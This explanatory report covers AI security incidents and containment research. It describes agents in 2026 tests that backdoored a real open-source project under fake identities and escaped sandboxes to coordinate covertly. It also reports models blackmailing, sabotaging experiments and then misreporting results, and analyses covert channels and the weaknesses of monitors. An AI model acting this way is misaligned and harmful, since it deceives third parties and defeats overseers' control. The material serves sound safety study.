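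Blocking accounts does little to stop an operator who has prepared for it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, names six companies, including Alibaba, and describes systems that automatically switch to another route when a developer blocks one. The routes include cloud providers, services that resell access to many models and remove information about the user, and a grey market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

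China has rejected the accusations, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC. The agencies' advisory agrees with Anthropic's account, but Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot inspect the traffic. Even if every allegation is correct, the companies obtained the models' answers, not their weights. A model trained on those answers will only partly imitate the original, but the original's developer cannot monitor or withdraw it.

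Most of this is fraud against software rather than social engineering, because an automated sign-up page usually involves no human decision. The difference matters for programmes that vet users, where staff read the applications. A convincing fake company might persuade those staff more easily than a stolen card would. The Free Press Journal reports Anthropic's allegation that MiniMax ran an access service through an undisclosed shell company. If true, this shows that MiniMax was willing to set up a false business, but not that it ever deceived a human reviewer.

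A buyer can also obtain a model's outputs without using a false account. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), such purchases are much harder to stop than direct attacks because the original conversations come from legitimate accounts.

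### What the outsiders needed, and how they were found out

| Case | What people did | What outsiders obtained | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Nobody is known to have fallen for them | Nothing known | An outside source told OpenAI |
| Axios library, 2026 | A maintainer believed a staged meeting | A route into OpenAI's release process | Security researchers spotted the poisoned versions |
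| Mixpanel, 2025 | Attackers sent deceptive text messages to a supplier's staff | Contact details of OpenAI's users | The supplier detected the messages |
| Mercor, 2026 | No deception reported | 4 terabytes of data, according to the thieves | The thieves publicised it, and Mercor confirmed a breach |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | A contractor's employee reportedly misused access | At least two weeks' use of the model | Somebody told Bloomberg |
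| KnowBe4, 2024 | Recruiters believed a false identity | Nothing | Security software caught the new employee |
| Californian defence contractor, 2024 | The employer believed a false identity | Export-controlled files | US prosecutors brought charges |
| Linwei Ding, 2022–23 | An insider stole files and misled colleagues | More than 1,000 files | Google learned of a talk in Beijing |
| False accounts, 2026 | Operators mostly deceived sign-up software | Tens of millions of answers | Anthropic analysed its own traffic |

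The attackers in the Axios case and the two false hires needed manipulation to gain any access. Ding already had access and used deception to avoid being caught. In the Mythos case, carelessness about permissions let outsiders in without their having to deceive an employee. Training every employee to recognise manipulation would therefore have prevented only some of these incidents.

In the cases in the table, outsiders obtained the use of a model, its answers, or information about how a company builds and runs its systems. None of the cases involved the theft of a leading model's weights. Developers may protect weights better than other things, or a theft may have stayed secret because a successful thief would have good reason to keep quiet.

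The people guarding access often did not discover the problem themselves. OpenAI and Google each needed outside information, and a journalist asked Anthropic about a group that had been using its model for two weeks. Automatic detection worked best when the intruder did something conspicuous, such as loading malicious software on the first day or sending thousands of requests.

Known cases can therefore give a skewed picture of the danger. The Mythos group showed its access to Bloomberg, Lapsus$ advertised its theft, and Ding appeared on stage. Intruders who want publicity or run a public business are much more likely to become known than an intelligence service that wants neither. Failed attempts are missing too, because a help-desk worker who refuses an odd request may not report it, and a company has little reason to publish it. The cases show which routes work, but not how often attempts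 succeed or which route attackers use most.

In June 2026, US officials suspected that a group linked to China had already used a method of bypassing the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) relays reporting by Semafor, which could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company. The suspicion may have been correct, but without published evidence nobody outside the government can tell whether an intrusion took place or whether it depended on deceiving anyone.

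## AI agents that pressed people to approve their actions

People carried out the deceptions in all of those cases. In July 2026, an AI agent under test used similar methods on a real software maintainer, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

### An attempt on a real software project

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what leading AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. Its *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a comparison of two cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practising attacks). Each agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI did 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July.

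Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. Five other models took none in the remaining 44 runs.

One Mythos 5 agent took the most serious actions after failing to get into the simulated network. In the network's records, it had found an email domain that a real developer of free software also used. SC Media explains that the agent wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's projects would give it control of a computer in the test. It opened an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and proposed a change to one of the projects. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* describes the change as malware hidden in what looked like an ordinary bug fix. The agent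 also emailed the developer and one other person under invented names, and left hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant.

Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and warned the maintainer publicly. The agent rewrote the history of its code to remove the evidence and said the malicious part had got in by accident. iTnews reports that the supposed fix contained a new version of the malware. The agent also joined the discussion from a second account, posing as a satisfied user who had reviewed the code independently. According to The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*, the agent timed its endorsements to look like independent opinions.

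Demir did not realise he was arguing with an AI, and the replies from the two accounts made him begin to doubt his own finding. He ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then rejected the change. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026).

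The false supporters resemble those in the XZ Utils case, but Jia Tan had spent months contributing useful work before anyone pressed for a promotion. The Mythos 5 agent had new accounts and no reputation. It also argued its case in a public discussion, where a stranger could inspect the code. If it had used only private emails, Demir would probably have seen nothing.

AISI credits human review with stopping the worst outcomes, but adds that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on vigilance rather than a technical barrier. The maintainer made the right decision only after a warning from a volunteer who had no duty to check the code. AISI did not notice the pressure on the maintainer as it happened. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped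 all the runs within an hour, three days after the unsanctioned actions began.

### The conditions of the test

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break out of a sandbox before they entered Hugging Face. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which the internet access was accidental.

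AISI also mistakenly gave some agents the instructions for the easier of the two ranges while they worked on the harder one, which led them to conclude that no solution existed within the rules. This can only be part of the explanation, because in some runs agents overstepped the limits even though they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI had not told the agents to avoid social engineering either. It says that such an instruction had not seemed clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

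The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used the accounts. Because one agent's early decisions may have contributed to several of the nine runs, the rate of nine in 43, about a fifth, is a poor estimate of how often a fresh Mythos 5 agent would do what those nine did.

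### Whether the model recognised real people

AISI could not say when the agent recognised that its actions affected the real world, or how far it believed the whole situation was a fictional test. The agent's written reasoning contained evidence for both, and it sometimes called the people it was deceiving "personas". The evidence was also indirect, because AISI at first saw only a smaller Anthropic model's summaries of the reasoning. The Record reports that one summary broke off with a refusal to assist with plans involving social engineering, and then resumed. AISI took this as evidence that the reasoning was deceptive. The refusal suggests that the reasoning contained a plan to deceive someone, but it does not show whether Mythos 5 believed that person was real.

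AISI later investigated this experimentally in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). During long tasks, when an agent's record of its work grows too long, software replaces it with a summary, and the agent continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious code and inserted up to 16 statements indicating, some indirectly and others explicitly, that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

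With about four of these statements in the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 statements. The researchers counted preparation as continuing, so some of these runs may have stopped short of a new attack. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs, so the prohibition was not a reliable barrier. It had far more effect than information about who would get hurt, however, which suggests that AISI's decision not to include one mattered a good deal.

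The model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated were often poor. In 90% of its answers to a direct question, it cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file isn't evidence of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that would let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for conclusions that help to complete a task.

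The errors all pointed the same way, but this is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems, because the maintainer was real and arguments for a true conclusion are less likely to be invalid. A better reason to accept the explanation is that less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so Mythos 5 was probably not simply unable to judge the evidence.

An agent's reasoning can mislead a supervisor who reads it, even when the agent isn't trying to deceive them. A reviewer who reads that the target is part of the exercise has little cause to intervene. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in one of the company's own incidents.

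Anthropic also replayed the incident from one point in the record. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The attack was therefore likely once Mythos 5 had reached that point.

### The same behaviour in other models

AISI had already tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) placed it in simulated security challenges and recorded whether it attacked software projects outside the task. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), it made such attacks in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.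 In some runs, GPT-6 Astra used false accounts to deceive developers or to argue against accurate security reviews. It still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed, local parts of the environment.

Järviniemi and colleagues then compared eight models on 100 scenarios. Each agent began with a summary of its earlier failures to solve the challenge, and another AI model simulated the outside world. The table shows how often the agents tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when they did not, the main reason they gave in their written reasoning.

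| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
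| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly found no way to carry it out, so a more capable model with GPT-5.5's disposition might go ahead. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because about three-quarters of its runs ended early when it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

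The newest Anthropic models may have had low rates because they behave better, or because they are better at recognising tests of their behaviour. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of its runs, while the later Anthropic models did so much more often. The researchers could not separate the two explanations. GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, so it might be more careful if it believed the situation was real. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, whether or not the targets existed.

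A different set of scenarios can give a very different rate. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulation runs with Mythos 5.1. The same model tried to deliver malicious code in only one of AISI's 300 runs. The two results don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's figure covers other kinds of harmful action, but neither is a general rate of misbehaviour for the model.

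### Obedience or a fault that is hard to remove

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, does not think the July incident shows an AI "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. AISI gave agents built to find security flaws a hard target, an internet connection and no filters. On this view, the agents found an unintended shortcut to a goal people had set, as machine-learning systems have long done. Mitchell is more worried about people who deliberately equip capable agents to do harm.

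Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, wants people to take the incidents "extremely seriously". Agents from several developers have chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful. The developers have billions of dollars at stake in preventing this and have not managed to, which suggests to Hobbhahn that the problem is hard to fix and not specific to one company's training, though the science is, in Hobbhahn's view, too immature to show whether the behaviour is inevitable.

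They disagree mainly about where the fault lies. The experiments partly support Mitchell, because a plain prohibition stopped most of the replayed attacks, so the people who wrote the instructions could have made the incident much less likely. But Mitchell's explanation doesn't account for the large differences between models. If an agent attacks outsiders only because someone asked it to hack, eight models given the same scenarios should not have rates ranging from 0 to 60%. Something about Mythos 5 made it treat deceiving a stranger as an acceptable way to finish the job. The later models' lower rates might show that developers can correct this, contrary to Hobbhahn's fear, but the models' awareness of being tested makes the result hard to interpret.

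### Blackmail and a public attack

The July agent relied mostly on deception. Two earlier cases involved threats and public shaming.

In June 2025, Anthropic published simulations in which a model managed a fictional company's email. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In the main test, Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and several models from other developers made similar threats in about 80% or more. Anthropic deliberately left the model few other ways to prevent the shutdown, so these rates describe an extreme situation. In a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it made the threat in 55.1% of runs where it judged the situation real and 6.5% of runs where it judged the situation a test.

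Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) say in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress with newer models on the original blackmail tests. They then looked for failures in other simulated situations and found several, including models coaching people to disclose confidential information.

In one scenario from Lynch and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro had objected twice to an experiment at a fictional AI laboratory, and the project leader had restricted what it could post. The model then secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 runs, and in some of these it reported that all had gone well. In the run they describe most fully, it admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked precise questions about the files it had used. A model that fails to persuade a gatekeeper may look for a way to act without approval, and a supervisor who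 asks only whether the work succeeded may not find out.

The other case happened outside any test, in February 2026, when an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to Matplotlib, a widely used free library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives an AI model broad permissions for its owner's personal use. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project had reserved the task for human contributors. The agent published an article in response, attacking him personally. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing his decision, which he did not do.

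Outsiders can't be sure how much of this the agent did on its own, because its owner could have influenced it through private instructions. The effect on a maintainer would be the same either way. Volunteers used to be able to reject a stranger's code with almost no consequences, but now doing so might bring a public attack on their character. A maintainer with less confidence, or more to hide, might accept the next request to avoid such an attack.

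### Willingness, skill and success

These cases are strong evidence that some models will deceive or threaten people when this helps with a task. The July agent did so to real people without being told to, and models from more than one developer did the same in simulations. The cases are weaker evidence for the older fear that a confined AI would try to talk its way out. The July agent was pursuing the goal its testers had set, and AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its test environment. But an agent that doesn't want freedom may still manipulate a gatekeeper who stands in the way of finishing its task.

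The evidence about the agents' skill at social engineering is mixed. The July agent kept up several identities, changed its story when someone challenged it, and made a correct observer doubt himself. It also chose a target that could not have helped it, and hid malware where a student could find it. The simulations provide little evidence of how well agents would deceive real people, because another AI model played the people. An agent could fool that model with a story no maintainer would accept, or fail to fool it with a story that would work on a tired, busy person.

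Both known attempts to pressure real maintainers failed, but two cases are far too few to show that such attempts usually fail. A method that worked three times out of four would still fail twice in a row about 6% of the time. Successful attempts may also have gone unnoticed. The Record reports that AISI has begun searching about 40,000 earlier test runs for behaviour it might have missed.

None of these real attempts targeted the people who controlled the agent's access. But in AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked its operators for permission before attacking, which GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. Help Net Security reports that Astra got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person reading the request could have refused it, but a busy engineer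 might well have sent the same reply.

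## Sandboxing and the channel between the AI and people

When an agent asks its operators for permission, as GPT-6 Astra did, the request leaves the test environment through a channel that somebody opened on purpose. A sandbox can control which files, programs and networks the agent reaches, but not what a person does after reading the agent's output.

### What a sandbox isolates

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. The model chooses an action, such as editing a presentation, and the sandbox carries it out. The sandbox controls which code can run and whether the action can affect anything outside it. For some tasks, the sandbox has no internet access.

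*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) lists six requirements for a sandbox holding an AI that might be as clever as its testers. Its example is a hypothetical AI trained to get the highest possible score in Super Mario Brothers. Human players have found bugs that let them run their own code inside the game and set the score to the largest number it can store. A capable AI could look for similar bugs in the computer that runs the game, and then in whatever that computer connects to, even if its only aim were a higher score. Testers would have to run the AI to find out whether it does this, so the test itself may be unsafe.

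| Requirement | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Block unintended channels | The AI sends signals by radio interference, or reads deleted files left on a disk. |
| Protect logs and debugging information | The AI alters the records, and its developers study a false account of what it did. |
| Provide reliable tripwires, which are automatic checks that the AI is working properly | The AI removes the checks or learns how to avoid them. |
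| Make runs reproducible | Developers see odd behaviour once and cannot repeat it to find the cause. |
| Allow a secure reset | The AI leaves something in the hardware that affects the next test. |
| Keep tests isolated from one another | Two experiments exchange information. |

The requirement on channels covers only unintended ones. A screen that shows an operator the AI's answers is an intended channel, and Babcock and colleagues leave developers to decide who may use it and how. They suggest that above some level of intelligence, nobody should hold a two-way conversation with an untrusted AI, and that at a higher level, people should handle even its log files with great care. This conflicts with the logs' purpose of letting people see what the AI did. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), by the same three researchers, adds that an alarm might have to withhold details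 of what triggered it, presumably because the AI could have written those details for whoever investigates.

Disconnecting a computer from every outside network (an air gap) keeps the AI off the internet, but the operator still reads its output on the screen. An air gap doesn't protect the test records or the hardware from tampering either. Babcock and colleagues also warned that developers may make unplanned connections across the gap to get around technical problems.

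Only a few people need to deal directly with a contained AI, so an organisation can screen and train them carefully. The 2017 guidelines point out that these people could face extremely clever trickery, and that the AI might also get messages to people outside the group. An outsider who doesn't know what the machine is may see no harm in plugging in a cable.

### The cost of isolation

Babcock and colleagues grade containment by how much it burdens developers. Light containment, such as a firewall or a virtual machine, takes about as much effort as adopting a software library. Medium containment noticeably slows the work. It might include preventing the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, or adding outside supervisors whom the organisation tests with drills. Heavy containment severely limits what the AI can do, for example by allowing it only a few yes-or-no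 answers and shuffling them before anyone sees them.

The 2017 guidelines predict that developers in a competitive race will reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind. Responsible developers might accept measures that keep costs within the same order of magnitude. A secure but awkward sandbox is also dangerous, because a researcher who runs into one of its limits may disable something important to get the work done, even if nobody has manipulated them.

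Developers could also make manipulation harder by keeping information about people away from the AI. The guidelines give as examples personal details of the researchers and books on psychology, negotiation and salesmanship. But an AI that is supposed to learn what people value needs much of the same information. Today's language models learn from huge amounts of public text, so it is too late to keep general knowledge of psychology from them. Developers can still withhold the names, habits and worries of the people who supervise a test.

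### Choosing from a fixed list

Some theoretical designs address manipulation itself by limiting what an AI can say or what it gains by saying it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) describe two of them in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*. The paper deliberately assumes the worst about a question-answering AI, or oracle: it is arbitrarily intelligent, it gets its highest possible reward for escaping, and at least one message would lead people to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that can write anything will write that message.

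A low-bandwidth oracle has to choose from a list of answers that people wrote beforehand and believe are safe. A choice among k options carries at most log2 k bits of information, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice among 1,000 options carries at most about ten.

Bits add up over repeated questions because each answer multiplies the number of possible sequences. Two yes-or-no answers have four possible sequences, three have eight, and n answers from a list of k options have k^n, so they can carry n × log2 k bits. A thousand yes-or-no answers can carry 1,000 bits, or 125 characters at eight bits each, which is enough for a sentence or two. A reader would have to decode the answers to read such a message, but a series of answers can also steer decisions without containing a hidden message.

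Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require people to settle the reward for each answer before asking the next question, and the oracle must care only about its next reward. Suppose any message of up to five bits is safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes ten bits. Two oracles could each supply half of the answer. This is safe if people can check the first half before asking for the second. But if they can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message, and both benefit when somebody reads it.

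The list removes the oracle's means of escape but not its incentive to escape. Settling each reward separately removes the incentive to spread a message over several answers. Both protections assume that the list contains nothing dangerous and that the oracle has no other way to signal. If it could choose which second of a minute to answer in, the timing alone could carry about 5.9 bits (log2 60), compared with at most one bit for a yes-or-no answer.

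The question matters as much as the list of permitted answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider it highly unlikely that a bare yes or no would get an oracle released, but if the question is whether the system is safe to connect to the internet, a yes is enough to get it released.

An oracle can also make its own answer come true. If it names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy that share and push up the price. The design suits questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anyone hears it. People can also ask some harder questions if they have a good comparison for judging the answer. To learn which research project is most promising, they could fund the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick does.

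A fixed list of answers rules out any work whose possible results people cannot write down in advance, such as a new computer program, a proof or an explanation. Babcock and colleagues thought that limiting an AI to a few multiple-choice questions would stop it from persuading people to let it out, but would also make it much less useful and harder to study.

### A reward only for unread answers

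Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, can give longer answers because it gains nothing from influencing a reader. It works as follows.

1. Somebody asks about a quantity F that will be measurable later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle gives its answer, o.
3. A random process decides whether to erase the answer, which means hiding it from everybody. The chance of this is small, for example 1%.
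4. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the true value of F, scores the answer and gives the oracle its reward.

The reward rule is:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

I_E equals 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose average score is highest when the oracle reports the expected value of F. A common choice is −(F − o)², the negative squared error.

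If q is the chance that the oracle's answer is erased, its expected reward is q times its expected score when the answer is erased. Because q is the same for every answer, the oracle does best by reporting the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. Suppose the profit in that world is equally likely to be 10 or 20. An answer of 15 scores −25 on average, while an answer of 20 scores −50. A message that persuades its reader to release the oracle brings no reward, because the oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

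Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, each company made a fixed profit. When people saw it, the profit was 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network published a prediction of 6. The network's error on unread predictions fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not, because it was still predicting what would have happened if nobody had read them.

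That mismatch can be useful because, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes, people who ask about future risks want predictions that they can then prevent from coming true. In the original design, the oracle learns only from erased answers, so with a 1% chance of erasure it would need about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored examples. The paper also proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning, so real users need not lose any answers.

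The design assumes that the oracle cannot influence the automatic scorer or the random process. With a squared-error score, every imperfect answer loses points after an erasure, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would have a reason to do so. People must also not respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second one's answer.

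The counterfactual oracle is suited to forecasts and measurements because a machine scores its answers. It can usefully predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors try the treatment after an erasure and the scorer receives the result. It cannot produce a research plan or an essay whose quality only a human reader can judge.

### An operator locked in with the AI

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a design in which a human operator sits in a sealed room with the computer. At each step, the operator reads the AI's text on a screen, types a reply and gives a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is closed, and pressing the button to open it ends the episode before the door moves.

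An episode has m steps. If the operator presses the button after step t, the AI's total reward is:

r_1 + r_2 + … + r_t + 0 + … + 0

The zeros stand for the m − t steps that remain. The AI chooses its actions to maximise this total and gives no weight to later episodes. The total is final by the time the operator can change a network setting or send an email, so the AI has no reason to persuade the operator to grant it access to the outside world.

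The AI still has a reason to influence the operator inside the room. It gains from an answer that seems right, even if it is wrong. It also gains by keeping the operator there until the time limit, because an early exit reduces its reward. Cohen and colleagues regard deception in this setting as a fault that people can correct by trial and error, since the AI has no goals outside the room. A team that discovers a bad answer could return and ask the AI for the best argument against its next proposal, which would make the team harder to fool.

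They consider blackmail more serious. The AI could threaten to cause harm outside unless it gets a high reward. They reply that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But the operator went in to bring back something useful, so doing nothing means discarding the work. An operator who doesn't realise a plan is harmful wouldn't know to discard it.

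Besides a well-built room, the proof requires that nobody tamper with the computer and that the AI learn that outside events cannot change its reward. The AI might instead come to believe that its reward is a number stored in the computer's memory, which a deceived operator could arrange to change after leaving the room. If nobody had ever changed that number, both beliefs would fit the AI's experience equally well.

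Cohen and colleagues deal with this by favouring models of the world that use little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ memory cells starts with a weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β lies between 0 and 1. If β is one half, each extra cell halves the weight. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model in which outside events affect the reward uses more memory than a true model in which the outside world stays frozen until the door opens. Under that assumption, they prove that the probability that the AI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches one as β approaches zero.

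The word "eventually" is important because the proof guarantees nothing about the AI's early behaviour. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. They also call their algorithm "wildly intractable" because it has to consider an immense number of possible worlds, so nobody can build the ideal system that the proof describes.

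Even a practical version would rule out work that needs contact with the outside world during an episode, such as searching the web, running a laboratory or negotiating with a customer. An operator could bring in a description of a disease and leave with a suggested treatment, but could not test the treatment until the episode was over.

### How agents work now

An agent working on a software task writes and runs code, installs other people's programs and often reads web pages, sometimes for days. No fixed list could include all its possible outputs. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared an AI with human debaters, the AI's average message had roughly 1,800 characters, about 14 times as many as a thousand yes-or-no answers could encode. Many agents also have to affect the outside world before the task ends, which the sealed room prevents, and people want to read the agents' results before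 judging them, which the counterfactual oracle does not allow.

Testing has moved in the same direction. In July 2026, for instance, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access. The precautions testers choose at the start can also become inadequate during a long task. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, thinks testers should reassess what an agent is allowed to do, and whether it should continue, each time it gains a new capability (reported in Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*).

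In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a sandbox with no direct internet access by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in the software that supplied program packages (OpenAI, 2026). They then used other software flaws and login details exposed online to enter Hugging Face's systems, where they looked for the answers to a test they were taking. They did this without persuading anyone, so people are not the only weak point.

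Some of the security gaps came from ordinary carelessness. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* reports that the agents also used a connection that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet.

The agents also broke the isolation between tests by using the shared store of program packages to leave messages for agents working on other tasks. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the store in early July, which erased the messages, but the agents had a new message board by 8 July. Armstrong and O'Rourke's warning about two oracles that combine their answers applies here, because separate limits on each agent are less effective when the agents can pool what they find.

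Escaping a sandbox can let an AI system contact people it could not reach before. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, mention that an Anthropic Mythos model escaped from a sandbox during safety testing and gained internet access so it could email a researcher about a task. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and asked the other agents to consent or object because the email might be social engineering. Another agent rejected the idea for that reason. The owner was not part of the test and would have had no reason to expect such a request.

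### Putting people back into the channel

Some fixes that security specialists proposed after the breach would rely more on human decisions. Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox* that such tests belong in a completely air-gapped environment. An agent in that environment still needs software packages. Keirstead, a critic of OpenAI's arrangements, told the technology news site The Stack that the agent should request them from human operators or other agents outside, who would put them in a location the agent can read but not change.

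This arrangement would close the route that OpenAI's models used. It would also send an operator a stream of requests from the agent, each with a plausible technical reason. Having another AI agent review these requests would not remove the risk of manipulation. During the Hugging Face incident, one agent stopped because running code on the company's systems seemed unauthorised, but it continued after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

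Keirstead added that high-security tests normally put the sandbox behind a hardware data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. A diode that let data only out would stop the AI from receiving anything from outside, but its text would still reach the reader. If the diode let data only in, nobody could see the results through that link.

OpenAI has since required automatic monitoring of the written reasoning of its more capable models in all training and testing that involves tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a sensible default because uncertainty now leads to a pause, so an agent gains little by causing confusion. The rule still depends on people who may be tired of alarms, and the 2017 guidelines warned that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seem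 to give false alerts.

The fixed list may be more practical for an agent's requests than for its work. Suppose an agent can request any of 500 approved packages by selecting its name, but cannot give a reason. Each request carries at most log2 500, or about nine bits, while the agent can still write as much code as the task needs. The operator would judge each request using a person's description of the task. Over 300 requests, the agent could in theory encode about 340 characters in the order of the packages, but someone would have to look for the message there to read it.

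This protection is weaker if the same operator also reads the agent's other output, which could make the operator more willing to approve a request. It also works only for needs that people foresaw. An agent that asks for something outside the list has to explain why, and somebody has to decide whether to believe the explanation.

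## Access control when any one person may be deceived

Someone will eventually believe a false explanation. An organisation must therefore arrange access so that one person's mistake does not cause a serious breach, an approach usually called defence in depth. RAND applies a demanding version to model weights, in which a layer of defence counts as independent only if it would hold after every other layer had failed completely. By that standard, two locks count as one layer if the same employee can open both.

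### Limiting what one person can give away

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer believes a caller posing as IT support. What the caller gains depends first on what the engineer's account can do. Under the principle of least privilege, an account has only the permissions its user's work requires. Permissions can also expire, and RAND recommends that nobody hold permanent access to the model weights. If the engineer has access for only two hours a week, an attacker who takes over the account at a random moment has about a 1% chance of being able to reach the weights. Expiry works best against quick thefts, because a patient attacker can wait for those two hours or persuade the engineer to request access.

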